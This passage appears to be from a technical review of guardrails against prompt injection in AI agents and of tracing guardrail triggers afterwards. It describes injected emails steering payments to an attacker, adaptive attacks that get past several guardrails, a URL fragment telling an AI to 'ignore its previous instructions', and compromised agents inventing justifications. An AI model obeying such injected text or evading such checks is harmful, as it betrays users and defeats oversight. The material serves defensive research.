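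He and colleagues then tested AttriGuard against an automated attacker that knew how the defense worked and could see its decisions. With up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases, the attacker succeeded in four cases (6.6%) when AttriGuard used Gemini 2.5 and six (9.8%) when it used Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not change the Gemini result. Every success involved a visit to one particular website, which an agent could plausibly regard as research for the user's task, so AttriGuard allowed the visit as supported by the request. He and colleagues do not consider this an attribution error, even though the attacker chose the website.

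### MELON and AgentSentry

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the user's request. Its guardrail runs a second copy of the agent that receives the same tool results but, in place of the request, a neutral task such as summarizing the content and carrying out any instructions it contains. If the two runs produce nearly the same tool call, the call apparently does not depend on the user's request, and the guardrail stops the agent.

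The copy has no task from the user, so it may act on an injected instruction several steps before the real agent does. MELON stores the copy's calls and compares each new call from the real agent with all of them. It compares numerical representations of the calls' meaning, because two calls with the same purpose can have slightly different arguments.

The copy would probably propose paying Mallory, and MELON would detect the match. But an invoice is also a request for payment, so the copy might propose paying Alice too, in which case MELON would stop a payment the user had asked for.

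With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. The agent completed 58.78% of the users' tasks during these attacks, down from 69.08%, and the second run roughly doubled the cost of using the model. Zhu and colleagues also studied 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. In about 73% of them, the harm was in the agent's written answer, for example when the agent persuaded the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, and AttriGuard has the same restriction, so neither can explain a guardrail trigger on the final output.

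*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that runs each time a tool returns a result. Its replays vary both the user's request and the external text. One replay replaces the user's request with a fixed diagnostic prompt, which has the model report whether the external text is meant to control the agent, quote the passages responsible and give the action they would lead to. Ordinary software then cuts those passages out of the text. For the payment to Mallory, the four replays should turn out as follows.

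| User's side | External text | Payment to Mallory? |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Original | Yes |
| Original request | Cleaned | No |
| Diagnostic prompt | Original | Yes |
| Diagnostic prompt | Cleaned | No |

AgentSentry calculates two differences from these results. With the user's request, the payment appears before cleaning and disappears afterwards, a difference of 1. The difference is also 1 with the diagnostic prompt, and AgentSentry intervenes because both are above zero. A legitimate payment to Alice should still appear after cleaning, so the difference with the user's request would be 0. When AgentSentry intervenes, the agent continues from the cleaned text. In a test where AgentSentry only stopped the agent after detecting a problem, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 92% to 55%.

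Repeating the test at every tool result also shows when a text takes effect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains instructions to forward the user's unread mail. The diagnostic prompt detects the instructions at the first tool result, but the agent's next two actions, looking up a contact and creating the event, are the same with and without them. The agent proposes to read the mail only at the third result, and does not do so when AgentSentry cleans the entry, so the entry caused this action but not the earlier two.

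Some instructions take effect more gradually, so AgentSentry also tracks the trend in its scores over three tool results and stores actions that the diagnostic prompt predicted earlier. On harmless tasks with the model Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and used two and a half times as many tokens.

### Conflicting test results

Zhang and colleagues also ran the other three guardrails on AgentDojo, where CausalArmor and AttriGuard did much worse than their developers had reported. The table gives the results for Qwen3-Max, with the attack columns averaged over three kinds of attack.

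| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks with a wrong intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 57.7% | 0% |
| CausalArmor | 12.0% | 53.4% | 66.0% |
| AttriGuard | 7.3% | 74.9% | 23.7% |
| MELON | 1.7% | 41.1% | 14.4% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 82.5% | 4.1% |

Zhang and colleagues were testing rivals to their own system, so the comparison may favor it. The test cases also differ. He and colleagues removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases because the attack needed only a text answer or because the user had told the agent to follow external text. Zhang and colleagues report results for 949 cases, and some of AttriGuard's failures may come from kinds of cases it is not meant to handle.

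The last column matters most for attribution, because a wrong intervention means that the test blamed a source when there was no attack. CausalArmor did this in two thirds of harmless tasks. The leave-one-out rule may often flag text that supplies necessary facts, which would explain the high rate. Most of these tasks still succeeded after CausalArmor cleaned the text, so the wrong interventions would do more harm in an incident report than in the running product.

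AgentSentry did less well outside the standard benchmark. Of 96 longer attacks, in which harmful text took effect after a delay, passed through memory or arrived in several parts, 11 succeeded against AgentSentry, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks against AgentSentry's own mechanism. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two succeeded against AgentSentry. Both relied on a wrong recipient in an ordinary-looking data field, so AgentSentry had no instruction to remove. Like a provenance label, a counterfactual test can show where an account number came from but not whether it is right.

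### Tracing a response after the event

An analyst investigating a trigger afterwards has more time than a guardrail and may want to examine single sentences. Testing them one at a time takes a lot of compute, because exact leave-one-out scores need one model run for each sentence, plus one for the full context.

ContextCite reduces the number of runs by removing many sentences at once. It makes 32 or more versions of the context, each with a random selection of sentences missing, and calculates how likely the model would be to produce the original statement from each version. It then fits a linear equation to the results:

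log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the statement and b is a constant. Each v is 1 if its sentence was present and 0 if it was missing, and each w is that sentence's score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the scores to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences. The analyst can choose any part of the response to explain, such as the phrase that triggered the guardrail.

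Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two kinds of prompt injection, one written by hand and one produced by automated optimization. In both, it ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The tests covered only a model's written responses to queries, so they do not show how well the method would identify what caused a payment at the end of a long run.

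Reading the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each token as it generates text, takes less computation. This worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues concluded that attention is not consistently reliable for this purpose.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates the leave-one-out score with less computation. One of its methods tests whole paragraphs first, then tests sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. For a document with 10 paragraphs of 20 sentences each, computing exact sentence scores takes 201 runs. Testing the paragraphs takes 11 runs, and testing the sentences in the top two takes another 41 on a much shorter text. In the paper's data, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so this method should seldom discard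 an important sentence.

AttriBoT can also reuse the model's calculations for the text before a removed sentence, and it can do some or all of the scoring with a smaller model, which only has to estimate how likely the response is, not write it. With all its methods combined, AttriBoT was more than 300 times faster than exact scoring, and scoring a response could take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

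Liu and colleagues measured AttriBoT's accuracy by how closely it reproduced exact leave-one-out scores on question-answering tasks, so any weakness in those scores also applies to AttriBoT.

### Two causes that each look unnecessary

Leave-one-out scores fail when two sources are each enough to cause an action. Suppose the stranger sends the instruction to pay Mallory twice, in separate emails. If either email is removed, the model still follows the other, so the log-probability of the 20-token call might fall only from −4 to −4.4, giving each email a score of 0.02. If the user's request again scored 0.10, the rule would flag neither email at τ = 0, although removing both would give a score of 0.60.

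Testing combinations of sources solves this problem. ContextCite's random selections leave out both emails in about a quarter of its runs. Each email makes a difference only when the other is missing, which is half the time, so each would get roughly half of their joint effect. Kim and colleagues suggest group tests, such as approximations of Shapley values, as future work for CausalArmor. A Shapley value is a source's average effect across all possible orders of adding the sources.

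AttriGuard avoids the problem by weakening all the external text together, so duplicate emails don't affect its test. The result shows that external text caused the call, but not which email did. An analyst could use this result to rule out the user's request, then test combinations of emails to find the ones responsible.

An attacker could also spread influence over so many pieces of text that none of them scores highly. Kim and colleagues consider this difficult, because in their tests one piece of text usually had the decisive influence on the harmful action. CausalArmor missed 37 longer attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the decisive text can be harder to find when it acts through memory or in several parts.

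### Proxies, chance and self-explanation

A proxy's scores measure what influences the proxy, which may differ from what influences the agent's real model. If the real model is more easily misled, the proxy may give a harmful email a low score. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and 0.88 when the smaller model had 1 billion. Those models belong to the same family and were tested on answering questions, so results could differ for an agent's tool calls.

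Kim and colleagues could not compare their proxy's scores with Gemini's own, so they tested whether CausalArmor still stopped attacks with different proxies. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, and those above 12 billion caught nearly all. This is good evidence that a proxy can work as part of a defense, but weaker evidence that its score is right in a particular incident. AttriGuard, MELON and AgentSentry avoid the mismatch between proxy and agent by running the agent's own model again.

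The same context can also lead to different actions when a run is repeated. He and colleagues set their models to minimize randomness and still saw some variation, which they attributed to providers sending requests to different computers or versions of a model. If a payment disappears in a single rerun without the email, the cause might be the missing email or chance, so an analyst should run each version many times. A payment that appears in 18 of 20 runs with the email and 1 of 20 without it is strong evidence that the email caused it. Leave-one-out scores need fewer repetitions because they measure the probability of one fixed action, regardless of which action the model chooses.

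Asking the agent why it made the payment is quicker, but its answer is not evidence of the cause. He et al. warn that a compromised model can invent a justification for a harmful action. The agent in CausalArmor's banking test similarly described an attacker's payment as a necessary step in the user's task. A model's explanation can still help an analyst decide what to test. AgentSentry uses the model's report to find suspicious passages, then removes them and checks whether the action changes.

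### Instructions the user wanted followed

Sometimes an external instruction causes an action because the user wanted the agent to follow it. MELON intervened in nine of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks with GPT-4o, and in all nine the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. MELON correctly attributed the actions to those instructions, since the agent would have done the same things without knowing who had asked. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases were real security risks because nobody had checked the instructions.

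He and colleagues excluded such tasks from their tests because anyone who can edit the list can add an item, and AttriGuard cannot distinguish that item from the user's own. Their rule for partial delegation is narrower. If a user tells an agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob when it is not, the page may determine which of them gets the email. Emailing Carol would require a further instruction from the page, so AttriGuard should still catch it.

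## Whether the user authorized the action

A counterfactual test can show that retrieved text caused a payment, but a guardrail also needs a reason to treat that payment as suspicious. CausalArmor and AttriGuard rely on an argument like this:

1. In legitimate work, the user's request is the main cause of the agent's tool calls.
2. Retrieved text was the main cause of this tool call.
3. Therefore this tool call is not legitimate.

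The AttriGuard paper (He et al.) describes the user's instruction as the primary cause of a legitimate tool call, with external text mainly providing evidence and parameters. But parameters can make up most of a call. If a user says "pay Alice" and a banking tool supplies her account number, the tool's result has a large influence on the payment call, even though the user chose the recipient.

AttriGuard tries to allow for this by keeping the facts in external text, but CausalArmor's score doesn't separate facts from instructions.

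### Moving one value from the user to a tool

Ahad and colleagues first checked whether the problem arises in ordinary benchmark tasks by examining 29 privileged actions in 25 harmless tasks. The user's request had more influence than the tool results in 75% of cases when the user had supplied the value the action needed, compared with about 17% when the agent had to look it up. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points.

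Those tasks also differed in other ways, so Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases that vary only the source of a detail needed for the action. In a payment case, Alice's account number comes either from the user's request or from a legitimate tool, while the user's permission, the payment and its effect stay the same. The cases are split evenly among sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack. For comparison, the researchers also scored an unauthorized version of each action, such as a payment to Mallory.

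The score follows CausalArmor's method, and a lower score more strongly suggests an attack. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B served as scorers.

| Result | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which moving the value to a tool made the authorized action look more like an attack | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change in score from moving the value | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average score of the unauthorized action, relative to the authorized action that used the tool | −0.53 | −0.46 |
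| Cases in which moving the value changed the score more than removing authorization did | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

On average, the harmless move shifted the score more than a real change in authorization did, by 0.65 with Llama and 0.50 with Gemma. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, although the Gemma result is much less consistent from case to case.

The score does contain information about attacks. The unauthorized action scored worse than the authorized one on average with both scorers, and in 17 of 24 individual cases with Llama and 23 of 24 with Gemma. The score also measured influence accurately, since more than 96% of the shift came from the value that had moved. However, it is a mistake to treat influence as a measure of permission.

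### Choosing a threshold

A less sensitive guardrail flags fewer authorized actions but also misses more unauthorized ones. Ahad and colleagues tried every threshold that could change a decision. At thresholds where the guardrail flagged no authorized action, it caught only 25.0% of unauthorized actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. At a threshold of zero, it caught 75.0% and 91.7%, respectively, but also flagged 62.5% and 72.9% of the authorized actions in the same comparison.

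These figures come from a version of CausalArmor's score that Ahad and colleagues rebuilt from the published description because the code was not available. They checked that the rebuilt score behaved broadly as reported. In a separate check, the rebuilt guardrail intervened in 18 of 26 harmless decisions, a share similar to what Zhang and colleagues found for harmless tasks.

The matched cases are also few and artificial. They isolate the effect of moving a value, but they can't show how often a deployed guardrail would make this mistake. The researchers supplied the unauthorized payments themselves, rather than having a model choose them, and measured the score.

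### AgentWatcher

A guardrail could use influence only to find the relevant text, then apply rules to decide whether that text is a problem. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It uses a model's attention weights to find three passages, each about 200 tokens long, that strongly influenced the proposed action. A monitor model then reads the passages together with the user's task, the action and a list of rules.

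One of AgentWatcher's default rules exempts harmless instructions that the task requires, and deployers can add rules of their own. For example, if the user asked the agent to read an email from Alice, a rule could exempt instructions in that email. In Wang and colleagues' own AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 22% to 1% or less, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 73% to 71%. Each check took about eight seconds.

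Ahad and colleagues ran AgentWatcher on their matched cases. When the external text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones, so it distinguished the two fairly well. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 24 actions of each kind.

The likely reason is that AgentWatcher looks for injected instructions, whether or not the agent is following them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the user wants to pay an electricity bill and the retrieved text contains an instruction to send money elsewhere. The monitor reports an injection even though the agent's proposed call only looks up a date. Such a trigger correctly identifies the injected text but doesn't show whether the user authorized the action.

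A trigger's consequences depend on how the system responds. In the version of AgentWatcher that Ahad and colleagues tested, a trigger canceled the pending tool call and removed earlier tool results from the conversation. On 200 inputs containing attacks, turning AgentWatcher on reduced attack success from 16% to 0%, but also reduced task completion from 60% to 28%.

### AttriGuard

AttriGuard automatically passes a call if a second run, with the external text weakened, produces exactly the same call. Otherwise, a judge model may review it. Ahad and colleagues ran the guardrail 240 times on authorized actions and 240 times on unauthorized ones.

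| Result | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 70 (29.2%) | 138 (57.5%) |
| Reached the later review | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked, as a share of those reviewed | 66.3% | 85.1% |
| Blocked, as a share of all runs | 47.1% | 36.3% |

The judge was stricter with unauthorized actions, but fewer of them reached it. The overall difference in blocking was −10.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −36.3 to +14.6, so AttriGuard could block unauthorized actions either more or less often than authorized ones.

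An unauthorized call passes automatically when the second run also proposes it. The weakened text may still have steered the model, but Ahad and colleagues could not establish that the conflicting instruction was responsible.

These tests end at the guardrail's decision, but an agent can continue after a block. Ahad and colleagues therefore also ran AttriGuard live on 14 ordinary tasks, running each task five times for each combination of text and guardrail setting. The table shows how many of the 70 runs per combination ended in each outcome.

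| External text | Authorized outcome, guardrail off / on | Unauthorized outcome, guardrail off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 41 / 35 | 0 / 0 |
| Agrees with the user | 60 / 52 | 0 / 0 |
| Conflicts with the user | 38 / 47 | 17 / 2 |

With conflicting text, AttriGuard cut unauthorized outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%, and the confidence interval for this reduction excludes zero. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that conflicting text would make the guardrail prevent more of the outcomes users had authorized. Authorized outcomes instead rose in that condition, though the confidence interval for the rise includes zero. The test used only one fixed conflicting instruction, which nobody had adapted to defeat AttriGuard.

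In 12 of the 13 cases where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized proposal, the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. But it also blocked nine authorized proposals, and the user did not get the authorized outcome in any of those cases.

The researchers also found a fault in the version of AttriGuard they tested. After it returned a set of tool results that were all empty, the next tool calls could run without the usual check. This happened to 18 of 168 privileged calls, two of which had the unauthorized effect. A local patch restored the check.

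Measures of task success would miss some of these failures. Of the 420 live runs, 13 passed the benchmark's task check even though the authorized outcome was lost. In a separate experiment, Ahad and colleagues had three models regenerate single privileged actions, then replayed the rest of each task. In 23 of 78 comparisons, the task still passed although the regenerated action or its immediate effect had changed. The model called the intended tool in 22 of those 23, so the tool's name is weak evidence that the agent did what the user wanted.

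### How much a user can delegate

A user who lets a tool supply an account number delegates a small decision to it. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to take both the account and the amount from the bill. An attacker might add a note to the bill asking for a second payment of the same amount as a "service charge". This payment would use the same tool and look related to the task.

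| Request | What retrieved text may decide | What it may not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Alice $100 | Her account number | To pay Mallory instead |
| Pay my latest electricity bill | The account and the amount | To make a second payment |
| Do everything on this list | The actions themselves | Hard to determine from the request |

He and colleagues exclude the last kind of request from AttriGuard's aims. A causal test can't help if an attacker adds an item to the list, because the list is supposed to drive the agent's actions. The user may have had only the existing items in mind but didn't say so in the request.

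Wang, Li and Tian argue in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) that such cases do not violate authorization. They appeal to discretionary access control, a traditional computer security model in which the owner of a resource decides whom to trust with it. On this view, a user who tells an agent to act on a file has chosen to trust the file. If someone has tampered with it, the user's trust was misplaced, but the agent did not exceed its authority.

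This argument works better for the list than for one of the paper's own examples, in which the user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says that her details are in a certain folder. An attacker changes a file there so that the agent invites someone else. The user let the agent rely on the file for Alice's address, but not for whom to invite, so the invitation seems just as unauthorized as the payment to Mallory.

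The paper's technical point is sounder. The benign and attacked runs use the same tools in the same order, and the address comes from the same kind of source in both. A guardrail that compares only these features must therefore allow both runs or block both. The paper estimates that about 40% of AgentDyn's tasks explicitly delegate trust to retrieved text, and it excludes two successful attacks of this kind, out of 60 samples, from its results.

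Researchers disagree about how much delegation the standard benchmarks contain. Weng and colleagues say that most requests in existing benchmarks already specify the action. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) says that every AgentDojo request leaves sensitive details to untrusted text. Of the 29 benchmark actions that Ahad and colleagues examined, the user supplied the needed value for 8, left it to a tool for 11 and did some of each for 10.

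Even full delegation can't override a limit set by the user's employer. If the employer caps payments at $500, a guardrail can enforce the cap without identifying what caused the payment.

### Fixed policies and user confirmation

A policy on recipients checks permission more directly than a causal test does. CaMeL's email policy, for example, requires that the recipients come from the user and that all of them be allowed to read the contents. A similar rule for payments could require the user to name the payee but allow the account number to come from elsewhere. This rule would allow the payment to Alice and stop an openly labeled payment to Mallory, regardless of how much each depended on retrieved text.

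Such a policy covers only the details its author thought of. AgentWatcher (Wang et al.) points out that an attacker could leave the recipient unchanged and have the agent add a phishing advertisement to the email.

Another weakness of a fixed list of approved recipients is that it allows or blocks a recipient regardless of what the user asked for. Sequeira and colleagues describe a contact named Lily, whom users legitimately email in some tasks. In another task, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, and an injected instruction tells the agent to email Lily with text the attacker supplies. Including Lily on the list lets the attack through, while leaving her off blocks the legitimate emails. On Sequeira and colleagues' own benchmark, Progent, a system that enforces written rules on tool calls, blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs.

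A guardrail can also ask the user to confirm the action. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) includes this among several possible responses to an action whose authority is unclear, along with inspecting it, running it in isolation and blocking it. Confirmation can supply authority that the original request lacked, but only if the user can recognize the problem. A message that names Mallory as the payee would help, but one that shows only an account number probably wouldn't, because the user was relying on the agent to find Alice's number. Frequent requests for approval would also remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

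### Systems that combine provenance and authorization

Four systems from 2026 try to establish what the user permitted and compare it with where the action or its details came from.

AuthGraph, the system in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, builds two graphs. The first sets out which tools the agent should need and where each sensitive value may come from. It is written by a planning model that receives only the user's request and the list of available tools. The second graph records what the agent did. A checker compares the two graphs. It also looks for each value in the original tool results, because an injection could have misled the model that built the second graph.

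In the mailbox case, the plan could require the payee's name to come from the user and the account number to come from the mail. A call to pay Mallory would fail the first requirement. But if the stranger's email gave a false account number for Alice, a call using that number would pass, because the mail tool returned both emails. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AuthGraph can't detect false data from an approved source.

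**ARGUS** examines the retrieved text more closely. It first extracts the limits of the task from the user's request, leaving unknown details open, and then labels each part of a retrieved document as benign or anomalous. Before an action that changes something, it traces the action's arguments back to the passages that support them. If any of that support is anomalous, it checks whether the benign passages alone would be enough. It also checks that the action stays within the user's task. In the electricity bill example, the amount and account on the bill could support one payment, but the note about a service charge should support nothing.

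Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on AgentLure, their own benchmark of 320 attacks on tasks that depend on retrieved details. ARGUS allowed 3.8% of attacks and completed 87.5% of harmless tasks. MELON allowed fewer attacks, 1.6%, but completed only 65.0% of harmless tasks. When people who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote the attacks, the success rate against it rose to 5.9%. Most of the increase came from misleading messages between agents, whose success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.0%.

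AIRGuard keeps separate records of where information came from and who granted authority. Qin and colleagues point out that a document can contain a valid email address without making its owner an authorized recipient. Each grant of authority has an issuer, a scope and an expiry, and a web page or tool result can't be an issuer. Later steps can narrow but not widen the user's permission.

This strictness can also stop agents from completing harmless tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on DTAP-150, a benchmark of tasks in areas such as finance and law, AIRGuard reduced attack success from 18% to 6% but cut completion of harmless tasks from 94% to 76%. ARGUS allowed 4% of attacks and completed 52% of harmless tasks, far below its result on AgentLure. With GPT-5.4-mini, adding AIRGuard's policy to the prompt cut attack success from 22% to 17%, while enforcing the policy outside the model cut it to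 4%.

**Agent-Sentry**, which is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' AgentSentry, learns from earlier runs. It has the agent report the source of each argument, then uses a classifier to compare the pattern with legitimate and malicious examples. If the result is unclear, it compares the argument values with those from earlier legitimate runs. A judge model then checks actions that are still unclear against the user's request. On Sequeira and colleagues' own benchmark, the classifier settled about 96% of decisions, and the system allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks.

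The table compares results with and without each guardrail. Agent-Sentry's baseline is 100% because its developers tested it on recordings of successful attacks and successful harmless runs. Its row shows results on held-out runs for the version that uses fixed rules instead of a trained classifier.

| System | Test | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthGraph | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% |
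| AuthGraph | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% |
| ARGUS | AgentLure, GPT-4o-mini | 28.8% → 3.8% | 92.5% → 87.5% |
| AIRGuard | DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| AIRGuard | AgentTrap (malicious add-ons for agents), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| Agent-Sentry | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 100% → 6.8% | 100% → 87.1% |

Each row gives results reported by the system's own developers. Sequeira and colleagues also report a better result for a version of Agent-Sentry that allowed 95.1% of harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks, but they fitted that version to the same runs they tested it on.

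Ahad and colleagues did not run their matched cases on any of these systems, but Agent-Sentry's results contain a similar error. Sequeira and colleagues trained the classifier version on their own benchmark, where most users give at least one sensitive detail. When they tested it on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. They attribute the drop partly to new patterns of tool use and partly to delegation, because harmless actions that took all their details from untrusted text looked like attacks.

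## Reconstructing an incident from the record

A guardrail works while the agent is running, when the system still has every message and document. An investigator usually starts later, with whatever the deployer saved. By then, a web page the agent read may have changed, the user may have deleted an email it read, and the provider may have updated the model.

### What to keep

Each of the five questions about a trigger needs different evidence.

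| Question | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Position | The checkpoint, the exact passage flagged, and the versions of the classifier and its policy |
| Origin | Every message with its role and author, and retrieved documents as they were when the agent read them |
| Cause | The full text the model received, the versions of the model and system prompt, and all tool arguments and results |
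| Authority | The user's request, the deployer's limits and any confirmation the user gave |
| Responsibility | Who controlled each component, who changed it and when |

The log also has to continue past the trigger, because Ahad and colleagues found that after a block an agent may finish the user's task, abandon it, or make further calls that skip the usual check.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and for other components such as guardrails. It also recommends keeping a change log for each new version and a record of each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it. An incident report should give the exact model version and, where possible, the random seed and other settings needed to run the system again.

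*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts causes into system factors, such as poor filtering; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page; and cognitive errors, such as misreading the user's request. One prompt injection can involve all three, so an investigator who finds the malicious page still has to ask why the filter missed it and why the model followed its instructions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had earlier suggested that logs label each use of an external tool and its output, and noted that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents.

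Ordinary logs are often too coarse to identify the source of an incident. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case involving GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research summaries from web pages and a collection of documents. One summary contained false information. The log listed the research plan, the pages visited and the requests to the model. These entries ruled out a manipulated page and an invention by the model, which left a poisoned document as the suspected source. But the collection might hold hundreds of documents, and the log did not record which ones the application had opened.

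The analyst found 1,895 function calls in the source code that could have brought in outside text. Clues from the log narrowed these only to 1,518. Cai, Kim and Liu built a tool, Origin, that groups such calls by the kind of source they read, so an analyst can limit the search to calls that read stored documents. Analysts using it narrowed the search to the one correct call in each of eight attack incidents on five applications. Origin covers applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, but not agents in which the model chooses what to do next.

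If the application had logged each document's file name just before loading it, the log would have identified the poisoned file directly. Developers often omit such details because they did not foresee the attack, or turn off detailed logging to save computing time or protect privacy.

A log can also contain the right records but not the links between them. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used saved runs of agents working in a simulated bank. Before each tool call, the agents had to cite the inputs they relied on, using labels such as "in-3". Two other models acted as investigators, reading the logs to identify which records contained a certain value, such as an account number, and which of those records the agent had cited.

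One of these readers, Sonnet, found every earlier record containing the value, but it could not identify which record "in-3" referred to without the table matching labels to records. In 28 cases without the table, the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient, but Sonnet named a source in 26 of them. It guessed correctly in 22, but someone reading an incident report could not tell those guesses from findings. Both readers gave more answers that the evidence supported when they had the table. Even with the table, a citation shows only which source the agent named, which may not be the one that influenced it.

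### Tracing standards

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation, such as a call to a model. According to the software company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 added three generative AI fields for system instructions, input messages and output messages. Later versions added details of tool calls, an event for evaluations and a span for retrieval. OpenTelemetry also includes identifiers for the conversation and the data source, and a free-text explanation of an evaluator's score.

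These fields can preserve much of what the model received and produced, but they leave gaps in attribution. A data-source identifier might identify the user's mailbox but not the stranger who sent the email. A deployer could record a guardrail's score as an evaluation, but would also need to record the action the guardrail took. NVIDIA has its own fields for a guardrail's name, type and reason, and documents its guardrail events as separate from OpenTelemetry's conventions. Two products could therefore follow those conventions but record the same kind of trigger differently.

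The conventions may also change. They now have their own repository. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, described it as still in development, with no official release as of August 21, 2026. Deployers who adopt the conventions should save the version number with the log so that investigators can interpret the fields later.

### A link with a hidden instruction

In March 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for detecting and investigating prompt abuse. Its five steps are to find out which AI tools people use, monitor their prompts, restrict access, investigate and respond, and maintain oversight. For the investigation, Microsoft recommends using Sentinel, its security monitoring service, to connect AI activity with outside links and file access. Audit logs from Purview, its data-protection product, provide a trail of prompts and documents.

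In Microsoft's example, a finance analyst receives an email with a link to an article on a trusted news site. The link's fragment, the part after the # sign, contains a command for an AI to ignore its previous instructions and summarize the article as highly negative. The browser doesn't send the fragment to the site's server. When the analyst clicks "Summarize this article", the AI tool puts the whole link into its prompt, and the hidden text can bias the summary.

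The analyst submitted the instruction as part of the request, but the instruction came from whoever created the link. The case resembles the pasted email, except that the analyst probably never saw the instruction. The analyst authorized a summary but not a slanted one, and Microsoft stresses that the analyst "has done nothing unsafe".

The news site's server log would not contain the URL fragment with the instruction, and an investigator who fetched the article again would find an ordinary page. The instruction survives only in places that keep the full link, such as the email and the prompt. If the tool's log recorded the article's address without the fragment, the bias would seem to have come from the model.

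The company had also not approved the tool in the example. Its security products might detect that the analyst used the tool, but the prompt may exist only in the vendor's records. Microsoft gives no figures for how often its playbook catches such cases.

### Replaying a run

An investigator who has the exact prompt can test whether the fragment caused the bias by running the summarizer repeatedly with and without the fragment. If the article contains bad news, both sets of summaries may be negative, and the fragment may have made little difference.

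An agent's run is harder to test because it has many steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a system that restores the conversation to the point before a chosen step, changes one element, and has the agent make all later decisions again. The investigator can have the agent repeat its decision, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or switch to another model. The system runs each version many times and reports the change in the share of bad outcomes, with a confidence interval.

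Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with an embedded instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. A guardrail on tool calls would fire when the agent issues the refund, after it has already decided to do so.

Repeating an early decision also changes everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference. In the refund case this should be the decision to refund, since no later change could prevent it.

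This rule can mislead when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose both steps went wrong in the original run, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent tries again. Repeating only the second step lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, a drop of 0.7. Repeating the first step means repeating the second too, so the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a drop of 0.91. The two drops add up to 1.61, although the probability can fall by only 0.91 in total.

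Shapley values avoid this double counting. In a synthetic test with these probabilities, Shah's system assigned the two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step a value of about zero.

Shah tested the system only on small artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real incidents is unknown. The method also does not cover real tools with side effects. An investigator replaying the payment to Mallory would need a simulated bank, or each rerun might send more money.

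### When a replay differs from the original

An unchanged replay should sometimes reproduce the incident. If it never does, comparing it with an edited replay is useless. Yun and colleagues ran an agent twice with a suspected source and twice without it. The incident did not recur in any of the four runs, so they could not tell whether the source had mattered.

Hosted models' output varies partly because providers process different users' requests together. Shah found that a model running locally on one request at a time, with a fixed seed, reproduced its output exactly. But the rest of the system can vary too.

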